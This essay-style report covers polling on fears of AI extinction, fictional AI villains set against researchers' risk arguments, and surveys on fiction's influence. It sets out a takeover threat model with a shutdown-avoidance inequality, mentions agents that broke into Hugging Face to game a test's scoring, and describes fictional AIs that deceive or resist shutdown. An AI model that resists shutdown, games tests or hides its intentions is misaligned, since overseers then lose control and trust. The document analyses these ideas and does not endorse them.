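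A single poll in September also cannot show whether people would have answered differently in June. Pollsters tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so there are many more figures for the weeks after Amodei's essay than for quieter months. Those figures may also reflect a temporary peak in concern. The ABC poll came later, but its question was different, so its lower figure for extinction does not show that people had become less alarmed.

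### A comparison with Russia

People outside the United States also worry about losing control of AI. The polling firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were "more likely justified or more likely exaggerated" (in translation).

Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a survey of Russians about fears of losing control of AI. Of those surveyed, 18% thought the fears definitely justified, 41% probably justified, 24% probably exaggerated and 7% definitely exaggerated, while 10% could not say. The newspaper writes that more than 60% thought the fears justified, but its figures add up to 59%.

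This is close to the 63% of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. However, the Russian question was about losing control, which might fall well short of extinction, and people can think a fear is justified without feeling it much themselves. The age pattern also differs. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. In the ABC poll, younger Americans were more negative, with 65% of those under 30 saying that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Since the questions differ, this does not prove that young Americans fear losing control of AI more than young Russians do. But the Russian result suggests that such worry is not merely a product of American party politics or local fights over data centres.

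### Slowing down, and trust in the companies

If people thought the danger was negligible, they would have little reason to want AI development to slow down. Most Americans do seem to want this, though the size of the majority depends on the alternatives. One of the simplest questions came from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, whose poll Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October. Together with the September polls, it gives this picture:

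| Poll | For slower development | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% say slowing down would be good | 13% say it would be bad |
| Quinnipiac | 30% want companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% to slow down | – |
| Politico/Public First | 48% want a pause | 31% want to continue, 22% don't know |

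Support was lowest in the Politico poll, where people had to choose between a pause and continuing for the sake of AI's benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, so people could favour caution without demanding a halt. CBS News likewise describes its respondents as wanting to slow development but not stop it.

People may find it easy to support a slowdown if they do not expect to give anything up for it. Two poll questions made the trade-off clearer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said that safe and responsible development was more important for the US than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. Neither question asked people to give up a product they use or pay more for it. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea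 that most people see the danger as too remote to bother with.

Few people trust AI companies to deal with the danger. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none. Still, about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying. Only 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. Many people may find a warning more credible when a company issues it about its own product.

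### Danger to whom, and when?

Americans are slightly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society and 49% that it was bad for them personally. Almost as many people called AI extremely bad for themselves (15%) as for society (17%). About half of Americans, then, think AI harms them as well as other people.

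The gap looks much wider for jobs. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but only 27% of workers in the Gallup poll worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. This need not be denial, because if AI eliminated a quarter of all jobs, everyone could correctly expect many jobs to go while only a quarter of workers needed to fear for their own. The rise in the Gallup figure suggests that more workers now think they could lose theirs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the I-35 motorway around the clock.

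It is much less clear how soon people expect a catastrophe. The Politico poll was about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, Quinnipiac's was about "future" systems, and the ABC poll mentioned no date, so a respondent could call extinction a significant risk with the year 2200 in mind.

People in the field often do give dates. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, warned in November 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was reacting in part to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim that he and the company's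 Claude chatbot had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Members of Congress responded with new demands for a pause. The American polls on extinction described above all predate these warnings, so they cannot show whether the public shares this urgency.

In the earlier survey, most people expected superintelligence within a few years, if at all. This is some evidence that the public does not place the danger in the distant future, although people can expect the technology soon without expecting a disaster soon.

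### AI in the midterm elections

Worry matters less politically if people forget it when they vote. In a telephone poll of 1,057 registered voters from 1 to 19 October, Gallup asked how important each of 11 topics would be to their vote. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, 50% answered "extremely important" for the economy, 50% for healthcare, 47% for the war in Iran, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change, which came last. The same top three lead the list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

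UA.News does not name AI among the topics, so it is unclear whether Gallup asked about it. If Gallup did, AI ranked below the war and no lower than climate change, which means that between 29% and 47% of voters called it extremely important. Otherwise, Gallup's pollsters apparently considered at least 11 other topics more worth asking about.

AI did appear as an issue on election day, in the form of data centres. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, and big majorities opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took this as a sign that data centres had been a top issue. But when voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second,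 according to CBS News' national exit poll (2026).

These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues a major factor but can choose only one as the most important. The first kind of question shows that people are thinking about an issue, and the second shows what they consider more important.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear of AI. The buildings are noisy, and some people object to them on environmental grounds, so someone might oppose one nearby while thinking chatbots are a harmless toy. People who fear extinction from AI might not care where the computers are.

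Even a voter who cared greatly about AI safety might not have known how to vote on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People therefore gave AI safety high priority within AI policy, but they may still have cared more about their own cost of living.

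By the end of 2026, most Americans thought danger from AI was likely enough to worry about. Many also expected AI to harm them personally, mostly in ways less dramatic than extinction. The danger was still remote in the sense that other issues came first when they voted. These polls don't show whether people thought a catastrophe was years or generations away.

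## What dangers have novels and films shown, and do they resemble those researchers describe?

Stories about dangerous AI usually show machines turning on the people who made them. Many researchers fear instead that a capable system will pursue a badly specified goal and harm people because they are in its way. A few stories come close to this, and one of the closest appeared in 1947. The most famous films tend to give the machine a human body, a grudge or sudden self-awareness.

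### From Butler to Asimov

People imagined intelligent machines long before they could build any. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens that can think and speak. In legend, he also made Talos, a bronze giant who threw boulders at invaders of Crete. Cave and Dihal argue that these early machines mostly stood for simple hopes, such as a servant who always obeys. Darker stories followed in the Middle Ages. The scholar Roger Bacon was rumoured to own a bronze head that could answer any question, and such tales usually end with somebody destroying the head. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist's creation turns on him, though it is made of flesh and is not a machine.

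In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler described a danger that still sounds modern. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to a New Zealand newspaper that June, argued that human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People keep the useful designs, improve them and give them more power to regulate themselves. Over many generations, machines would become the superior race. Butler expected them to treat us kindly, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to feed and repair them. People would become a little more subservient each day, without any revolt, until they could no longer go back. He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

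Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago because they feared what the machines would become. The book is a satire, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the warning. It is also unclear whether the computing pioneer Alan Turing was serious when he cited *Erewhon* around 1951 and wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* treats the reference to Butler as a sign that Turing was joking, but others have quoted his remark as a sincere prediction.

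In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a vast Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. They come to worship it. No one understands the whole of it any more, so when its repair system starts to fail, nobody can mend it. The civilisation dies because its people have forgotten how to live without the Machine, not because the Machine rebels.

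Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of a synthetic living substance, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. A woman who pities them persuades a scientist to make them more human. They come to resent their masters and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. By then the woman has burned the formula for making new robots, so the robots face extinction too. Cave and Dihal call the fear of such a rebellion the most potent of all our fears about AI, and writers have retold the story with each new technology.

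Isaac Asimov disliked such revolts and gave the robots in his stories three built-in laws. A robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch some selenium from a pool with danger nearby. Its designers have strengthened its instinct for self-protection, so it runs in circles at the distance where the danger balances the order, while the men who need the selenium run out of time.

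Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is more unsettling. Four supercomputers, the Machines, run the world's economy, and they seem to be making small mistakes that harm people who oppose them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have extended the first law to cover humanity as a whole, concluded that humanity needs them, and removed their opponents' influence. They keep this secret so that people won't resist. Calvin thinks the result may well be good for everyone.

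In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who researches stories about AI, says she finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics. The laws are meant to cause trouble, she explains, because Asimov would have had no story if they worked perfectly.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the danger comes from a single instruction. An inventor named Sledge, horrified by a war that his own discoveries made possible, builds robots called humanoids "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in an ordinary American town and do all the housework. They also stop people from driving, playing sports or using sharp tools, because people get hurt that way. When this makes someone miserable, the humanoids treat the misery as another harm and cure it with drugs or brain surgery. Sledge made their instructions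 very hard to change because he feared that people would misuse his invention. He tries to destroy the central machine and fails. The main character ends the story with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

Some newspapers were just as gloomy at the time. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to Oxford University Press, they warned that the first electronic computers would turn "the controlled monster" into "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". When a pilot version of Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Reporters wrote all this decades before *The Terminator*, though well after *R.U.R.*

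### Computers and robots on film

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault that the crew cannot find, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips and kills everyone on board except one of them, who then shuts it down. The film barely explains HAL's behaviour, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the cause is conflicting instructions. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, and then its controllers ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew.

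In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain, with orders to prevent war. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, it launches a missile to make them restore it. It then announces that it will rule humanity, which it considers the surest way to keep the peace. The computer's designer is still defying it when the film ends, but has no prospect of success.

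In *WarGames* (1983), the US military replaces the officers who turn the launch keys with a computer, because too many of them refused to fire in a drill. A teenager breaks into the system and starts Global Thermonuclear War, which he thinks is a computer game. The computer does not distinguish the game from a real war and tries to find the launch codes so that it can win. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

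In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It later sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. The Terminator has become the standard image of dangerous AI well beyond America. Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a 2019 survey for Germany's computing society in which 76% of respondents knew the name.

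In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won their war against people. People blotted out the sun to deprive them of solar power, so the machines farm human bodies for energy and keep the prisoners' minds in a simulated world. This would not work, because a body consumes more energy in food than anyone could extract from it.

Two films from the 2010s are more intimate. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha, who turns out to be talking to thousands of other people and in love with hundreds of them. She and the other systems eventually outgrow human company and leave. In *Ex Machina* (2015), a programmer visits his employer's remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. The employer is really testing whether Ava can manipulate the programmer into helping her escape. She succeeds, kills the employer and leaves the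 programmer locked inside.

The most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, from 2023 and 2025, update the plot. A cyberweapon called the Entity escapes its makers' control. It falsifies information so that nobody can trust what they see on a screen, then takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. Several governments would rather capture it than destroy it, but Tom Cruise's character stops it.

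### Japan's friendlier robots

These films and most of the novels come from Britain and the United States. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report that grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, contrasts them with Japanese fiction. Intelligent machines in Japanese fiction usually have bodies too, but they are less often servants and more often friends or tools.

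The manga hero Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, is a kind robot child whose adventures ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, which first appeared in 1956, is a giant robot that a boy operates by remote control. Japan's closest equivalent to the Terminator in fame is Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a hapless schoolboy.

Stories with friendly robot heroes still contain dangers. Astro Boy fights many hostile robots. Tetsujin-28 obeys whoever holds the controls, so criminals keep trying to steal them, and Doraemon's gadgets go wrong largely because the boy he helps uses them foolishly. In the last two series, the danger comes from people misusing machines that work properly. The Royal Society gives a few famous examples rather than a count, and Japan has also produced darker works such as *Ghost in the Shell*. Still, the examples show that a rich, technologically advanced country can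 produce stories about AI other than those about a robot uprising.

### Counting hopes, fears and villains

A list of famous works naturally favours the ones people remember. Cave and Dihal looked more widely in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which draws on 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The pairs below are theirs, and the stories are added as illustrations:

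| Hope | Matching fear | A story about the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *RoboCop* (1987), in which a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | "With Folded Hands" |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | "The Machine Stops", *Her* |
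| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | *R.U.R.*, *Colossus*, *The Terminator* |

In Cave and Dihal's scheme, control determines whether a story is about the hope or the fear in each pair. A robot soldier that is reassuring while it obeys becomes frightening once it stops. An analysis presented at a Royal Society workshop, which drew on subtitles from more than 100,000 films, similarly found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in those about AI.

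Cave and Dihal trace the fear of uprising to people's contradictory wish for machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs intelligence and initiative, but those qualities would also let it refuse to obey.

Uprising is only one of the four fears, though it has produced most of the famous villains. The most useful count of AI villains comes from a blog post, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. The blogger trained a model to classify any AI character in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries as friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films of the 2020s and is the villain about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in 70 years. This means about seven in every 100 recent mainstream films have an AI villain.

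The count is rough. It is not peer-reviewed, and the blogger does not report checking the model's answers against a human reader's. A summary may also leave out a minor robot, and *Terminator 2* has an AI on each side. Still, the count found roughly as many friendly AIs, such as WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 cartoon, as hostile ones like Skynet, which casts doubt on the idea that cinema shows AI only as an enemy.

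### The danger researchers describe

The best-known argument for extinction risk depends little on whether a machine is friendly or hostile. It has three steps. First, it is hard to tell a machine exactly what you want. Programmers have to use something they can measure or describe, and a system may satisfy the description in a way they would hate. Second, a more capable system finds more of these unwanted solutions. Third, some things, such as money, computing power and freedom from interference, are useful for almost any goal. They would help a system designed to cure cancer as much as one designed to make paperclips, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

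Being switched off, on the other hand, would hinder nearly every goal. Suppose a system cares only about finishing its task and would succeed if left alone. Let q be the chance that people switch it off first, and c the chance that it ruins the task by trying to disable the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − q. If it tries to disable the switch, and this works whenever it doesn't ruin the task, it succeeds with probability 1 − c. It therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever

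c < q

This condition does not depend on the system's task or on any feeling about people. It can hold for a system that is not conscious and does not value its own life.

The weak point is the assumption that the system cares only about its task. Critics doubt that real AI models pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Some researchers hope to build systems that are unsure what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as useful information about it. If that works, such a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

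The pattern in this argument has already appeared on a small scale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been interested mainly in a test's scoring, and nobody has suggested that they hated the company.

Researchers also worry about misuse and about biased decisions on loans or policing. Some describe a slower loss of control that doesn't require machines to disobey. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better or more cheaply, until human wishes had little influence.

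### Which stories come closest?

The works can be compared by whether the machine follows a badly specified goal, whether it seizes power as a means to something else, and whether it does so without hatred or a sudden awakening:

| Work | Badly specified goal | Power as a means | No hatred or awakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Yes, if the Machines have misread the first law | Yes | Yes |
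| *WarGames* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Colossus* | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| *2001* | Yes, according to the novel | Yes | Mostly |
| *Ex Machina* | Partly | Yes | No |
| *The Terminator* | Barely explained | Yes, in the sequel | No |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Barely explained | Partly | No |
| *The Matrix* | No | Partly | No |
| *R.U.R.* | No | No, the robots want to be masters | No |
| *Her* | No | No | No hatred, but an awakening |
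| "The Machine Stops" | No | No | Yes |
| Butler's letter | No | No | Yes |

"With Folded Hands" matches the argument almost step by step. The humanoids' instruction sounds harmless, and the disaster comes from following it thoroughly. They spread because more of them can protect more people, and they resist interference because it would leave someone unprotected. Because they are polite throughout, a program that sorted AI characters into friends and foes could easily class them as friends. Counting villains is therefore a poor way to measure how often fiction has shown this danger.

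*Colossus* and *WarGames* match the dangers researchers describe nearly as closely as Williamson's story does. Unlike his story, both show governments giving a computer control of nuclear weapons because they trust it more than they trust people. HAL is a less certain case. It kills people who plan to disconnect it and says it is protecting the mission, which fits the researchers' argument well. But as it loses its mind, it also says it is afraid, and many viewers conclude that it simply wanted to live.

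*Ex Machina* is more relevant than its seductive robot suggests. Ava's maker gives her a reason to escape and a lonely man to manipulate, and she uses him as a tool. She may hate her maker, with good cause, but she seems to feel little about the man she abandons. Skynet's response to the operators who tried to switch it off in the *Terminator* films also fits the argument, but people remember the war of extermination and the red-eyed skeletons that fight it.

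A work can be low in the table and still be realistic. Butler and Forster described something like the slow handover of decisions before anyone had built an electronic computer, and *Her* anticipated people falling in love with chatbots. *R.U.R.* is the furthest from anything researchers expect, since its robots are in effect an enslaved working class, but later writers copied its plot more than any other.

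### What drama adds

The most visible thing fiction adds to AI is a body. The Royal Society offers three explanations. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. They also expect machines to do human jobs, so they imagine metal versions of the workers. Finally, film and television need something to show on screen. A human actor can play a robot with a recognisable face and feelings, whereas a real AI system is a program running in a data centre, possibly in thousands of copies at once.

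The two *Mission: Impossible* films about the Entity show how hard it is to dramatize an AI villain without a body. Stat Significant's blogger complains that the Entity lacks charisma and that characters spend much of the 2025 film's first hour explaining its plan to each other. Both films also give Tom Cruise's character a human villain to fight, probably because the writers foresaw this problem.

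Malice also helps a story because it gives the audience a villain to hate. The Register (2016) observes that most fictional AIs reflect human motives, and suggests that we would rather imagine a machine that wipes us out than one that finds us irrelevant. Researchers who fear extinction describe a machine that wipes us out because we are irrelevant to its goal, and such indifference is difficult to act. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", though real systems "have no malevolence".

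When a machine awakens in a story, it becomes a character and the plot gets a clear turning point. The argument about switches and goals involves no such moment. A system can become dangerous by gradually getting better at its job, and its makers might welcome each improvement.

The hero also usually defeats the machine. An astronaut disconnects HAL, a teenager teaches a military computer to give up, and Tom Cruise's character traps the Entity in a portable drive. This ending almost always requires a machine that has one weak point and shows its hostility while people can still stop it. Researchers who fear a takeover instead expect that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until resistance was useless, and that it could have copies in many places. *Colossus* and "With Folded Hands" are unusual in letting the machines win, and neither is nearly as famous as *The Terminator*.

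Conflict is hard to avoid in fiction because a story about a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull, as the Royal Society notes. Studios choose new films based on what old ones earned, which pushes writers towards a particular kind of conflict. The report quotes Lana Wachowski, co-creator of *The Matrix*, as saying that "Originality cannot be economically modelled." At the time, the *Terminator* series was about to reach its sixth film.

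Newspapers have a similar incentive, since they need a familiar picture quickly. The Royal Society found that many British outlets used the Terminator when they wrote about AI safety. Javorsky told Scientific American that it also appeared in all the early coverage of her institute's warnings. A careful argument about badly specified goals could therefore appear under a photograph of the Terminator's metal skull.

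### Do such stories mislead?

The Royal Society thinks stories about AI can do harm. According to its report, most people know little about how AI works, so their expectations come from the products they use and the stories they hear. Exaggerated hopes can feed a bubble and then destroy confidence in the technology when it disappoints. False fears can lead governments to regulate the wrong thing and draw attention away from existing problems that make poor stories, such as unreliable digital infrastructure, biased decisions and loss of privacy. The report also argues that the debate about jobs suffers if people picture only robots replacing workers one at a time and overlook new kinds of business.

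In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) describe a similar gap between familiar images such as the killer robot and the more realistic questions that AI raises for policy in the near future. They interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction.

The Royal Society's warnings are informed opinions from its workshops. The report did not measure whether films had changed people's minds or government policy. In 2018 it said that many stories dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away", and it doubted whether human-like AI would ever be possible. The Hugging Face break-in has made it harder to treat loss of control as a distant problem. None of the agents that broke in had a body, so the report's complaint about humanoid robots has held up better.

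In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG, the political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction is about people and has to make AI almighty or magical to serve the plot. Real AI, she wrote, is a technical tool that companies use for translation or recruitment, and its dangers are more ordinary. Police forces in the United States, for example, have used software that learns from past records and so directs officers towards the groups they already suspected, mostly African Americans. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann likewise interprets *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated setting.

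Defenders of the films usually rely on the same reading, arguing that it is unfair to fault metaphors for getting the technology wrong. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, sees Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* as metaphors for any oppressive system that allows no dissent. Her best example is a 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which replaced the novel's human rulers with an AI. She suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is accused of, would also replace the court with an AI.

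This reading suits some works much better than others. *R.U.R.* is plainly about workers and their masters, and *Ex Machina* deals at length with men who build women to their own specifications. But we learn nothing more from the humanoids' instruction to guard people from harm by treating it as a metaphor. Williamson said he wrote the story because he worried that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences, and he was thinking of the recent atomic bomb. He was writing about technology as well as about people who want to feel safe. A metaphor can also contain a sound idea about machines, whether or not its author cared about them.

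In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) traces the claim that superintelligent machines threaten our existence to stories that people in the AI industry have taken literally. She therefore rejects the complaint that films have distorted a sensible scientific warning. She calls the claim an irrational anxiety that lets a resource-hungry industry avoid responsibility for the damage it does to the environment and society.

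The history gives Heffernan some support, since Turing did cite *Erewhon* when he wrote about machines taking control. But whether the condition c < q holds for a given system doesn't depend on where the idea came from, and the way to challenge it is to show that real systems don't have goals of that kind. Her point about attention is stronger. A company that talks about the end of the world may face fewer questions about its electricity use.

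Others value the stories because they let people examine a fear before they have to act on it. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction also helps the public discuss such scenarios openly, dismiss the unfounded ones and consider the far-fetched ones fairly. Sarah Dillon, who helped lead the research behind the Royal Society's report, describes science fiction as a vast body of thought experiments. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought fear could also be useful, since frightening stories about nuclear power had helped make the industry concerned about safety.

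However, a thought experiment is only as good as its assumptions. Williamson's polite humanoids illustrate why a helpful machine might refuse to be switched off better than a robot with a shotgun does, but far more people are probably familiar with the robot.

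## Do people take their ideas of AI from fiction, and which way does it push them?

Many Americans say they get information about AI from films and television. Yet researchers have found little evidence that stories about hostile machines turn people against AI in general. Keen viewers of science fiction are often more favourable to AI and robots than other people, probably in large part because people who like technology choose to watch it. Fiction seems to give people a clearer picture of machines they have never encountered, and it may make some fans more opposed to autonomous weapons. But almost all of this evidence is older than ChatGPT.

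### Three ways a story could change beliefs

The communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out cultivation theory in 1976, when television supplied most of the stories that Americans shared. They argued that people who watch a great deal of television over a long period gradually come to picture the real world as it looks on screen. The usual example is violent crime, which is far more common on television than in most neighbourhoods. Heavy viewers tend to think the world is more dangerous than light viewers do. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, because what viewers see depends on which kinds of programme they watch.

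On this theory, a single film hardly matters, but themes that recur across many films shape what people expect. People who have watched films about hostile machines since childhood should think a real takeover by machines more likely than people who haven't, and each further film should add a little to that belief. But many films have friendly machines, so people who watch all kinds of science fiction might end up no more frightened than anyone else. They should instead come to expect AI to have what friendly and hostile machines share, such as a body.

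Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. In a 2000 study, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued that people absorbed in a story are less inclined to dispute what it implies and tend to think better of its hero. Films about hostile machines should therefore make a viewer more fearful only if they absorb her, and one that thrilled her at 14 could matter more than 20 that she half-watched. The direction of the effect depends on the story, since absorption in a film about a lovable robot should make her fonder of robots.

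People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This often works because common events are easy to remember, but vivid events are too, even when they are rare. If people judge AI this way, someone who immediately thinks of Skynet when she hears about AI should rate a takeover as more likely than someone who has to search her memory. Reminding people of *The Terminator* just before asking them should raise their estimates further, and the effect should fade with time.

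Fiction can shape what people believe about AI because they don't keep it strictly apart from fact. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people read stories and then used information from them, some of it false, to answer questions about the real world. When other researchers put such information into a fantasy story, readers still used it, but less than when the setting was ordinary. A film about robots in the future may therefore influence beliefs less than a hospital drama.

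### What comes to mind when people think of AI

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas that roughly matched the census for age, education and gender. Respondents could name several sources of information about AI. Nearly half (560) said they got information from entertainment media, almost as many as named the news (572).

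Their beliefs did not much resemble film plots, though. Half thought AI could replace human jobs and 44% thought it could surveil people, while only 19% thought it could take over the world and 7% thought it could feel emotion. People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over.

People who got information about AI from fiction were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got it from the news. This may be weak evidence of either source's influence, because the questions about sources and beliefs both let people tick as many boxes as they liked, and someone who ticks many boxes in one list may well tick many in the next.

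Nader and colleagues also asked for one word to describe AI. The most common answer, from 37%, was a robot or android. Another 11% named a future technology, often a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2. But when asked directly whether they thought of AI as having a body, only 16% said yes, and 51% said it depended on the context. If films have taught the public that AI is a robot, most people don't hold that belief very firmly.

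A larger survey put a similar question in the respondents' own words. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Two people independently sorted the answers, some of which fitted more than one category:

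| First thought about AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Science and technology in general, such as robots or computers | 48% |
| Harm or loss of control, such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs | 13% |
| Science fiction | 11% |
| A real product or use, such as Alexa or self-driving cars | 9% |
| Benefits to society | 9% |

Only 35 of the 1,936 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to name a work of science fiction but no more likely to mention harm or loss of control. People whose first thought was of science fiction were no more opposed to AI than others, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between respondents.

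Far fewer than half of respondents in 2020 thought of the Terminator first, which counts against the idea that it dominates judgments of AI because it is the easiest example to remember. However, many respondents typed only a word or two, and a person who typed "robots" may have been picturing one from a film.

In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) tested memory more directly. She asked 410 US residents to explain what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, and then to name as many robot characters as they could. They then watched a video of Ray, a real humanoid robot, and said how much they trusted it and whether they would work with it on a project.

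People described robots in dull, practical terms, as programmed machines that perform tasks for humans. The characters they remembered were more colourful and mostly friendly. Among the most common were R2-D2, C-3PO, WALL-E and the Transformers, but also the Terminator. The number of characters someone remembered was not significantly related to how they described robots or what they thought of Ray.

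That null result is weaker than it sounds, because the degrees of freedom Banks reports imply that these tests used only 49 people, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. She had far more data on how people felt about the characters. Those who remembered good and sympathetic characters were more likely to trust Ray, to think it had feelings and to accept the invitation to work with it. But this accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and people inclined to like robots may simply like fictional ones too.

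### Why keen viewers look favourable to AI

The most quoted finding comes from the March 2020 survey by Brewer's group. According to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, a university news article, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers supported developing AI, compared with 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Brewer called this "particularly fascinating" because science fiction films often portray AI negatively.

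These percentages don't account for other differences between the two groups. Brewer and colleagues later found no significant relationship between science fiction viewing and support for AI after adjusting for gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, trust in scientists, and how much people followed and discussed technology. In the same survey, 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri supported AI development, against 51% of those who did not. Both gaps could simply reflect that some people enjoy new technology more than others.

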